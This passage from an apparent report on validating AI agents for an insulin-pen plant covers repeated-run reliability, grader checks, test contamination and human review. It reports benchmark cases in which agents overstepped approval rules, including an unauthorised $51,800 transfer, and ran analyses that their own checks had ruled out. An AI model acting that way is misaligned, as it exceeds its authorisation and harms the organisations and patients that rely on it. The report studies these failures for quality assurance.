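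Real agents can show correlations this high. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 55% of its 200 attempts at the 25 tasks in which nobody gave it further instructions. If those attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 62%. Rupawalla instead resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together, and got an interval of 39.5% to 70%. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.56 for this model, and roughly 0.1 to 0.75 for the other combinations of model and task type. The plant should therefore estimate its own correlation in a pilot instead of using a published one.

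Repeated runs can reveal reports that the agent sometimes gets wrong. If it fails on a particular report 10% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the problem, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends additional runs where results vary or mistakes have more serious consequences. The plant could run each high-severity report 30 times and every other report five times. If it counts a report as correct only when every run is correct, it can apply the 59-case and 299-case rules by treating each report as one case.

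### Average success and success on every run

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. If one always fails on the same 10% of reports and another fails on a random 10% of its runs, both are right 90% of the time. But if each report is run ten times, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of reports, and the second on only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

The plant would handle the two agents differently. If the first agent's failures all involve one machine, the plant can exclude that machine from the intended use. The second agent could fail on any report, but running each report three times and sending any with conflicting answers to an engineer would catch most of its mistakes. This would not catch the first agent's mistakes, because it would give the same wrong answer all three times.

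Rupawalla's results show how much the measures can differ. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks on which all eight attempts succeeded. In the multi-turn tasks, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions.

| Model | Single-turn: average | Single-turn: all eight | Multi-turn: average | Multi-turn: all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
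| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Gemini completed 19 of the 25 single-turn tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it completed none of them in all eight. A demonstration showing one real success on each of those 19 tasks would have been badly misleading about its reliability.

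*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) found the same kind of gap when it ran 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency procedures. In 31% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Two models had almost equal average success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on 42.5%. When an agent failed because it left out a step, it often performed that step in another run of the same task. For ten of the 12 models, this was true of more than half the omitted steps.

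*AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on underspecified tasks. Two models each solved 49% of the tasks with an ambiguous constraint at least once in three runs, but one solved 25.5% in all three runs and the other solved 31.3%.

Sampling explains only part of the variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero wherever the vendor allowed it, but outcomes still varied. Agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Bank-World used newer models, which were still inconsistent.

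None of these tests involved deviation reports, so the plant can't use their percentages to predict how its own agent will perform. Many of the benchmark tasks are deliberately difficult, and searching an archive to draft a summary may be easier. But the studies are good evidence that a single run of each test case isn't enough, and that the plant should ask its vendor for results over repeated runs.

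Long tasks make consistency harder to achieve. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 20 independent steps correctly in only 82% of runs. For 95% success on the whole task, it would need about 99.74% on each step, and the plant would need almost 1,170 faultless runs of a step to support that figure. In practice, the steps aren't independent, because a poor search phrase can spoil everything that follows, though sometimes the agent notices and searches again. The plant should therefore base acceptance on the whole task and use results for single steps to find out why runs fail.

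### Scoring actions as well as answers

An agent can give a correct answer without doing the work correctly. In Bank-World's single-turn tasks, agents reached the right main decision in 574 of 800 attempts. In 173 of those 574 (30%), they did not complete the required actions, and a test that checked only the decision would have passed them anyway.

Some failures involved records and permissions, which matter in any regulated plant. In one equipment-financing task, agents had to update a review note. In 31 of 32 attempts, they replaced the old note and lost its statement that the supporting materials were already attached. Rupawalla also audited nine multi-turn tasks for approvals. Agents made a payment in 255 attempts at these tasks and broke the approval rules in 41 of them. In one, Gemini transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised, even though it had read that a revised request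 was still pending. Grok made a payment in 67 attempts and broke no approval rule in any of them, although its overall success rate was among the lowest.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the pen plant's work. It tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality engineering, in which an early check determines whether a later analysis is valid. For example, if a measuring gauge is unreliable, an engineer should not analyse variation in the parts it measured. In matched pairs of tasks, the data passed the check in one version and failed it in the other. Agents correctly continued 92% of the time when the data passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, the agent recorded the correct result of the check and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

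The scorer read the log of what each agent did and counted a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent left it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of failed checks (interval 31% to 61%). The pen plant has to decide whether to score everything its agent does or only what affects the final summary. An unnecessary search that does not affect the summary may be harmless. But if the agent changes a record, the plant should count the change as an error even when the summary is accurate.

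The benchmark also tested a simple remedy, telling agents they were allowed to stop. For one model, correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. For the other 12 models, correct stops stayed below 50%. If the plant tells its agent to return "undecided" when no task template fits, the plant should test with reports that have a suitable template as well as reports that don't. Otherwise it could mistake an agent that gives up too readily for a careful one.

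For each run, the plant can use ordinary code to check that the agent opened only permitted records, made no unauthorised changes, and saved the draft in the right case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends reporting such results separately, including the prohibited actions the agent attempted and those the system blocked. It also recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs. A combined score would let a good summary compensate for an unauthorised change.

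### Using another model as the grader

Code cannot check whether a summary omits an important fact. If the plant has the agent summarize 300 reports ten times each and an engineer needs five minutes to grade each summary, grading will take 250 hours. The plant can instead give a second language model the original report, the summary and a list of specific criteria, such as whether the summary gives the number of affected pens. The model marks each criterion as met or not met.

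The plant has to check this grader before relying on its results. Overall agreement with engineers is a poor measure. If 2% of summaries omit an important fact, a grader that passed every summary would agree with the engineers on 98% of them but detect no omissions. Its kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

In Bank-World, GPT-6.1 Sol graded the criteria that needed judgement, and Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the same saved attempts. They agreed on 97.0% of the single-turn criteria and 96.4% of the multi-turn ones, with kappas of 0.863 and 0.884. Agreement was high, but the remaining disagreements changed which model had the highest average partial-credit score on the multi-turn tasks. Both graders were also among the models being tested. Rupawalla cautions that agreement between graders does not establish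 that a grade is correct. Two models may overlook the same kind of omission, particularly if they learned from similar text.

Engineers therefore need to grade a random sample of the summaries without seeing the model's grades. Because faulty summaries are rare, a random sample will contain few of them, so the plant should also test the grader on deliberate errors. Engineers could take 59 good summaries and remove or change one important fact in each. If the grader catches all 59, the plant can claim that it detects at least 95% of errors of that kind. Natural errors may be subtler than planted ones, so this figure is probably optimistic. The detection rate still matters, because if the grader misses half the omissions and reports a 1% fault rate, the true rate is 2%.

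Peng and colleagues checked that their automated scorer gave every reference solution 1.000 and an agent that did nothing 0.000. They point out that these checks can't reveal a rule that is wrong in both the tasks and the scorer, so they also had certified quality experts confirm the rules. The plant can check its grader similarly, with an ideal summary and an empty one. It also has to validate the grader as software that supports the quality system and pin the grader's version, since a silent update could change the test results even if the agent stayed the same.

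### Test cases the model may have seen

The PIC/S draft requires controls to keep test data out of a model's development, training and validation. It allows a company to split the data before training or to capture the test data afterwards. The plant can't split a vendor's training data, but it can test the agent on deviations that happened after the vendor finished training the model, which the model cannot have memorised. At 30 reports a day, however, the plant would wait more than six months for 299 high-severity cases, and the vendor might release a new version in the meantime.

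The plant could use older reports to reach the required number and compare the agent's results on reports from before and after the training date. Much better results on the older reports would suggest that the agent had memorized them, although the newer reports might just be harder. Keeping test cases secret also helps prevent memorization. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot access. A plant that sends its test reports to a hosted model has to rely on its contract to stop the vendor from training on them.

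An agent that doesn't remember the answers can also find them in the archive. If a test case uses a report of a leaking seal from last March, the archive may contain the closed record of that leak, with its final class and cause. For each test case, the plant should give the agent a copy of the archive as it stood on the day of the report.

The plant's engineers can also bias the test. Although they do not train the model, they write its instructions and choose its search settings. If they read the failed cases, adjust the instructions and run the same test again, the test cases become development data. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the agent, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 95%. If their results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one version would get a perfect score on 59 cases. The draft annex therefore requires a record of which data the company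 used for testing, when and how many times, and restricts who can see the test data. The FDA's device draft also warns against adjusting a model in response to its test results.

The plant may have no real reports of rare events, such as a contaminated cartridge. The draft annex discourages companies from generating test data, for example with generative AI, and requires a full justification if they do. The FDA's draft accepts synthetic data if the company comprehensively explains how it made the data and why the data is suitable. Engineers at the pen plant could write reports of rare events themselves and score them separately. These reports can reveal a weakness in the agent, but they can't show how often it fails in practice, because they weren't sampled from real work.

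### Confidence scores that do not track the truth

When a model classifies data, the PIC/S draft requires the system to log a confidence score for each result, where applicable, and to have a suitable threshold below which it makes no classification. A language model's token probabilities are not a suitable confidence score, so the plant has to find another score and test whether it works.

A company could ask the agent how confident it is, as Rabanser and colleagues did after each task. They measured two properties of the answers. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service benchmark,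 but not on the benchmark of general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

To use a confidence threshold, the plant mainly needs discrimination, meaning scores that separate correct reports from incorrect ones. An agent that is right on 80% of reports and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer can't use its score to choose which reports to check.

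Agreement between repeated runs is another possible signal. *GraphACM* (2026) uses the consistency of an agent's actions to predict success. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, its average discrimination score was 0.811, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps reviewers decide which cases to review first. But agents also behaved very consistently on some tasks they never completed, and no consistency threshold would have caught those failures.

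Whatever score the plant uses, a threshold can make the agent look better than it is. Suppose the test includes 300 high-severity reports, and the agent returns "undecided" on 30 of them and correctly rates 268 of the other 270. Its sensitivity is 99.3% if the plant excludes the undecided reports, but 89.3% if it counts them as failures. The FDA's device draft recommends this kind of worst-case analysis for software that discards low-quality inputs, because the discarded cases may be the difficult ones. At the pen plant, undecided reports go to an engineer, so the worst case is too pessimistic if engineers handle them well. The plant has to test engineers on the same 30 reports, because those reports may be difficult for people too.

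### Explanations that may not reflect the computation

The draft annex also requires companies to record which features of the test data contributed to a model's decision, and to review whether those features are relevant. It mentions SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input affected a result. They suit a classifier that uses a dozen measurements, since an engineer can see that it rejected a vial because of the fill level and not the lighting.

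These methods are much less informative for an agent. Its input may be several thousand words of reports and past records, and it makes a series of choices that affect one another. A score for every word's effect on a single choice wouldn't explain why the agent opened one record and ignored another. The agent's written rationale is easier to read, but it may not describe how the agent reached its answer. The FDA's device draft warns that poorly designed explanation tools could "significantly mislead users" and recommends validating such tools.

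The plant can meet the purpose of the clause by changing the agent's input and checking how its rating responds. Engineers could take a report that the agent rates high and change a fact that should matter, such as by adding that a test showed the fault had no effect on the dose. They could also change details that should not matter, such as the operator's name or a closing remark that the line restarted normally. If the rationale cites a lubricant problem from last year, they could remove that record from the archive copy and run the agent again. If it still rates the report high in 20 out of 20 runs, the record was probably not necessary to its decision, even though the rationale cited it.

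If each version is run 20 times, a drop from 18 high ratings to 6 is clear evidence of an effect, but a drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance. These experiments can show that the agent depends on something irrelevant, but they can't rule out irrelevant influences that the engineers didn't think to test.

### Investigating a failed test

Under the draft annex, the company must document, investigate and justify any departure from the test plan, any unmet acceptance criterion and any test data it left out. This includes runs that failed for technical reasons. If the agent times out on eight of 300 reports, the plant shouldn't drop those runs from the results, because the same timeouts would leave engineers without a summary in routine use.

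The pattern of failures across repeated runs helps to locate the cause. In Bank-World, all 32 attempts at one supplier-payment task failed. Rupawalla traced one attempt and found that the agent had read the amount already borrowed but left it out when calculating the remaining credit. Failure on every run suggests that the agent lacks information, misunderstands a rule or faces a faulty test case. If the agent fails on only some runs, it can probably do the task, and the plant may be able to fix the problem with a fixed sequence of steps or a check in ordinary code.

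Outputs sometimes vary because the instructions are ambiguous. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that operate a computer succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They examined randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task and variation in the agent's behaviour, and found that reliability depends partly on how people specify the task. If the pen agent includes equipment history in only half its summaries, the plant may never have told it whether to include that history.

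After any correction, the engineers can rerun the old test cases to check whether the agent now handles the known failures. Because they have seen those cases, the plant needs new ones to test whether the agent meets the acceptance criteria. The plant should hold back at least two complete test sets from the start, which for a 99% claim means about 600 high-severity reports, or more than a year of deviations.

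## Relying on human review

At the insulin-pen plant, an engineer would read the deviation agent's summaries and approve the tasks it suggests. The plant might want to test the agent less and rely on the engineer to catch its mistakes. This could save a lot of time, since collecting the 299 high-severity reports needed for a 99% claim would take more than six months. Whether this is safe depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the engineer would notice.

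### The exchange in draft Annex 22

Two clauses in the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 allow a company to put less effort into testing a model that contributes to a person's decision. In that case, clause 3.3 requires the company to include the person's responsibility in the description of the intended use, and to monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires the company to keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model, staff may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

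Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who described the misused classifier in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and thinks the human side is harder. In Bhandari's experience, most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. A process expert has to approve the intended use before acceptance testing starts. A company that adds a reviewer after a failed test has changed the intended use, so it should approve and test the new arrangement.

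The draft doesn't specify how much testing human review can replace. It also calls for "consistent performance", which an engineer could achieve by approving everything. The plant should therefore measure the share of errors its engineers catch, as well as whether they follow the procedure.

It is unclear how far the two clauses apply to language models, which the draft excludes from critical applications. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a note from the GMP training organisation ECA, presents both as requirements for generative AI in non-critical work. The draft itself says only that the company "may" consider the annex's other principles in such work. The plant would still be wise to follow both clauses for its summaries.

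### The Purolea warning letter

In *Warning Letter 320-26-58*, dated 2 April 2026, the FDA applied the quality unit's existing duties to unreviewed AI-written documents. The recipient, Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. During an inspection in October 2025, the owner told investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records.

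The FDA held that anyone who uses AI to help create such documents must check that they are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. It cited Purolea for violating 21 CFR 211.22(c) because the company had not done this. If Purolea starts making drugs again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that the company hadn't known this was legally required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

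That reply points to a limit of document review. A reviewer could have read every document the agents wrote, found no false statements, and still not noticed that process validation was missing. Only one who already knew the requirement would have looked for it. The pen plant's engineers face the same limit when the agent's search misses a relevant record.

The letter establishes that a company can't blame an AI agent for a missing review or for its own ignorance of a rule, but it does not prohibit drafting with AI. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), took the FDA's objection to be that nobody had reviewed the documents. The FDA did not describe the errors in them or explain how thorough a review has to be, so the letter gives little guidance to a company whose engineers do read what the agent writes.

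The Purolea case is also weak evidence of how AI affects a competent manufacturer, because the company would probably have been in trouble even without AI. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and the company had released products without microbiological testing or a review of batch records.

In the ISPE blog post *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr connects the case to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little scrutiny. This doesn't quite fit, because the FDA found no adequate review at Purolea that bias could have distorted. Bhandari's client did have reviewers, and they still approved the wrong answers.

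### Errors that look plausible one at a time

The client's tool, which had learned from a sterile site, underrated some deviations at a packaging site. Each rating on its own looked reasonable to the quality team. Only a periodic review of several months of results showed that the packaging site had no high ratings.

An approver might not notice if an agent never rates a deviation as high severity. Suppose 5% of a site's deviations are high severity. Even if every rating were correct, ten deviations in a row would include no high rating about 60% of the time, so an approver who saw ten would have no reason to be suspicious. Sixty in a row without a high rating would happen less than 5% of the time, but if several people share the approvals, none of them may see sixty from one site. Somebody therefore has to compare ratings over time as well as check each one.

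The approvers could still have done better on individual cases, because an experienced packaging engineer who rated each event from scratch might have disagreed with the tool. Bhandari gives no error counts, so it is unclear how many mistakes the approvers caught or missed. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

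### How often professionals catch AI errors

Most of the controlled experiments come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. Their overall performance improved with the AI, but in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to change an assessment they had originally got right. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

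In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified something, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answers. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public.

These rates count only cases in which wrong advice replaced a person's own answer. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong, so they do not mean that reviewers catch more than 90% of AI errors. Both experiments also suggest that forming an opinion first is only a partial safeguard, since some people still abandoned a correct answer. If the pen plant has engineers classify an event before they see the agent's proposal, it should save both answers and ask for a reason whenever an engineer switches.

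Experiments that focus on cases where the AI is wrong give more worrying results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of clinical systems and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen in routine work.

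Errors of omission also get past reviewers. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included many AI errors by design, but it is the closest parallel to an engineer who stops searching the archive because the agent has already listed the related deviations.

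Training may not solve the problem. Another trial in the same review involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. A training certificate is therefore poor evidence that a person will catch errors, although the trial cannot show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

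In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), letting the AI withhold uncertain answers partly offset the harm from its wrong advice. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with its advice, and 55% when it could abstain. But abstention also increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. The pen plant would need to check that its engineers don't treat "undecided" as a hint that nothing serious happened.

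The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. At the plant, approving a summary might take one click while rejecting it requires a written justification. The plant could make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason in both cases and linking each statement in the summary to its supporting passage.

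Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. When experts did tasks from their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of a language model's responses. The trial concluded that cardiologists identified most hallucinations and that those with the model made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they didn't notice.

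Sánchez reports that the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So the plant's existing second-person checks may also be less reliable than it assumes.

None of these experiments involved quality engineers reading deviation reports. Experts caught most errors in some experiments and missed more than half in others, depending on the task, the type of error and how easily they could check it. The plant can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own engineers, so it has to measure how many errors they catch.

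### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The most direct way to do this is to give engineers a set of agent outputs with known errors. Visual inspectors, who check filled containers for particles and cracks, often qualify in a similar way, on sets that include known defects. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* also uses visual inspection as an example of how validation teams already deal with variability.

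Drapeau argues that the acceptance criteria should cover specific failures, because nobody can test whether a reviewer "understands AI risk". Drapeau suggests testing whether the reviewer can detect an invented reference, an unsupported claim about cause, an output beyond the agent's intended use, and, when short of time, an altered fact. For the pen plant, an invented reference might be a deviation number that doesn't exist, though ordinary code can check this more reliably than a person. An unsupported claim might name the lubricant as the cause when the old record listed it only as a possibility.

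Suppose the plant inserts 15 errors of each of four kinds, and an engineer catches 54 of the 60. The catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. If all six misses were unsupported claims about cause, the engineer caught only nine of those 15, or 60%, with an interval from about 36% to 80%. The engineer would still meet a single pass mark of 90%, so the plant should set a minimum for each kind of error and insert more errors of the most dangerous kinds.

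The test must also contain correct outputs, because an engineer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. Adding 60 correct outputs would let the plant count false alarms, which matter because the agent is of little use if engineers keep rejecting its good summaries.

The catch rate and the agent's error rate together give the rate of uncaught errors. If the agent errs in 4% of reports and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, the remaining 30% amount to 1.2% of all reports. At 30 reports a day, that is about 130 uncaught errors a year. The plant may be able to accept that many summaries that omit a minor detail, but not that many serious deviations rated low.

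With the engineer who caught 54 of 60 errors, the expected share of cases with an uncaught error is 0.4%, but the confidence interval for the engineer's catch rate means it could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8%. A plant that reduces its testing of the agent also becomes less certain about the agent's 4% error rate, so it should calculate the result using the worst plausible values of both rates.

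Even a well-designed test probably overstates how well engineers will perform in routine work. Half the outputs in the example contain an error, and the engineers know they are being tested. In daily work, only one output in 25 would be wrong, and a reviewer who has just approved forty good summaries may read the next one less carefully. An engineer would have to review about 1,500 cases at that rate to encounter 60 errors.

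The plant can get a more realistic figure by occasionally planting an error in the ordinary queue. Engineers should know about the practice but not which cases are planted. The quality system must block these cases from taking effect and remove them after review, or a planted error could enter the real record or become a precedent for the agent. This check can supplement the initial test but not replace it, because at two planted errors a week the plant would take about seven months to collect 60, and those would be spread across all its reviewers.

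### Qualifying a person for one system, version and use

Drapeau proposes testing the person, system version and task together, so nobody would be "AI qualified" in general. The company would have to reassess the qualification if the person's role, the system, its version or the task changed.

Reviewers need to be reassessed when the software changes, even if the new version is better, because an improvement can remove the errors they were good at catching. Suppose half the agent's errors are crude and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 95% of the crude ones and 45% of the subtle ones. They catch 70% overall, so with a 4% error rate, 1.2% of cases contain an uncaught error. If a new version eliminates the crude errors, the error rate falls to 2%, but reviewers catch only 45% of the remaining errors, so 1.1% of cases still contain an uncaught error. A plant that kept using the old 70% catch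 rate would expect 0.6%.

The same reasoning applies to tasks. An engineer who reliably finds altered facts in summaries has not shown that they can judge severity classes. Drapeau also insists that a good reviewer cannot compensate for a system that is unsuited to its task, so the company must first show that the agent can do the task.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Suppose the plant has 12 reviewers and two uses for the agent, and the vendor releases four versions a year. Fully requalifying every reviewer for each use and version would take 96 tests a year. If each test has 120 outputs and each output takes five minutes, reviewers would spend 960 hours a year on testing. The plant could reduce this by staying on one version for longer. It could also test the new version first, and give reviewers a shorter test if the agent still makes the same kinds of errors. A shorter test would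 only detect a large fall in performance, but that may be enough when nothing else has changed.

Drapeau acknowledges two problems that qualification does not solve. First, unlike an operator on a filling line, who can see the process, a reviewer sees a finished text and may have no faithful record of how the agent produced it. Second, software can't share responsibility, so the person who signs is accountable for the whole decision. A plant that gives engineers too little time to check the outputs makes them answerable for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

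### When the agent is too fast or takes too many steps

A more basic objection is that people can't keep up with agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews overall performance. All three were designed with classifiers in mind, which give a person one output to judge, whereas an agent may take many actions before there is anything for a person to read.

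An engineer can keep up with the deviation agent's finished summaries. Reviewing 30 a day at ten minutes each takes five hours, and a deviation can usually wait until the next morning. Checking every step would take much longer. If the agent takes 20 steps per report and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one, 30 reports would require 20 hours of checking a day. The engineer will therefore read only the finished draft, which may look complete even if the agent chose a poor search phrase at the third step.

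Hurrying the engineer would make the review worse. In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct assessments for wrong AI advice more often, but they relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger.

Industry has proposed selective review instead. In its comments on the draft annex, ISPE (2025) called clause 10.5 too prescriptive and warned that such requirements could discourage the use of machine learning. It suggested that automated monitoring could flag anomalies and poor performance, so that experts would review outputs only when necessary. This would save a lot of time, but experts could miss errors that the monitoring didn't flag. Checking outputs one at a time would have passed the packaging site's ratings, because each one looked normal, though checking the site's monthly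 totals might have caught them. To show that the flags work, the plant would have to test how many planted errors they detect, just as it tests its engineers.

The plant can also choose what engineers review. They could check every draft before it takes effect, but follow all 20 steps only for a few randomly chosen reports. That would reveal a recurring fault in the agent's searches, though probably not a rare one. For what this review misses, the plant can rely on the narrow permissions and fixed stops in the agent's design, which work however fast the agent runs.

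Some agents act too quickly for a person to review each decision first. Suppose the plant let an agent adjust a filling pump once a second. An engineer who needed ten seconds to judge an adjustment could check at most one in ten, and by then the pump would already have filled cartridges using that adjustment. The engineer could still set limits on the agent's adjustments and stop the line if something looked wrong. But nobody would be reviewing the agent's decisions before they took effect, so the plant could no longer cite human review as a reason to test the agent less.

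## Getting changes approved in advance

The insulin company's test results and its reviewers' qualifications apply to one version of its software. It will want to change both the deviation agent and the dosing app it is considering for patients. Changing the app may also require the FDA's permission. A US device maker must generally file a new application before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Replacing the language model that records what patients say would probably require a new application. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 295 clearances of AI devices in 2025, with a median wait of 142 days. With that wait, a company that updated its model every four months would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

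With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), that review happens earlier, as part of the application for the device itself. In the plan, the company describes its future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make changes consistent with it without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notice if the device does not work as intended. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that section 515C applies to every type of device and that plans are optional.

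### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the guidance for AI devices. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 and still recommends that a plan have three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states whether software or staff will make the change, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and improving performance for a group of patients the device already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

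The modification protocol describes how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance against criteria fixed in advance, and release each update to users. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Otherwise, five successive updates might each lose one point of accuracy and still pass, leaving the app five points below the version the FDA reviewed.

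In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For example, the insulin company might plan a retrained model that recognizes more accents and a shorter conversation in which the agent no longer reads each number back to the patient. Each change might be acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous because the shorter conversation removes the patient's chance to catch the new model's mistakes.

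### Changes that fit and changes that do not

The guidance includes hypothetical examples. The middle column of this table shows changes that the maker listed in its plan and tested as promised.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
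| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care providers | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the alarm example, the maker retrained the model to improve its sensitivity and then noticed that it could also predict instability, which nobody had planned. Companies that build on foundation models should expect unplanned abilities too, because a newer model can often do things the old one couldn't. If the dosing app's next model could estimate carbohydrates from a photo of a meal, the company might be able to install it under its plan, but would have to keep that ability switched off.

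The maker must also follow the methods in its plan. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new application.

### When an update fails its criteria

The FDA recommends that the protocol commit the maker to recording any failure it can't resolve and withholding the update. The maker may test again if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a server fault that corrupted the test run. A disappointing accuracy score would not justify a retest. The maker also can't relax the criterion afterwards, because changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application.

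If a maker departs from its plan and releases the update anyway, the device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The lawful alternative is to submit the failed version in an ordinary application and argue that its benefits justify the loss.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used in retraining. Before releasing it, the maker also had to confirm that it was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

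### How many devices have a plan

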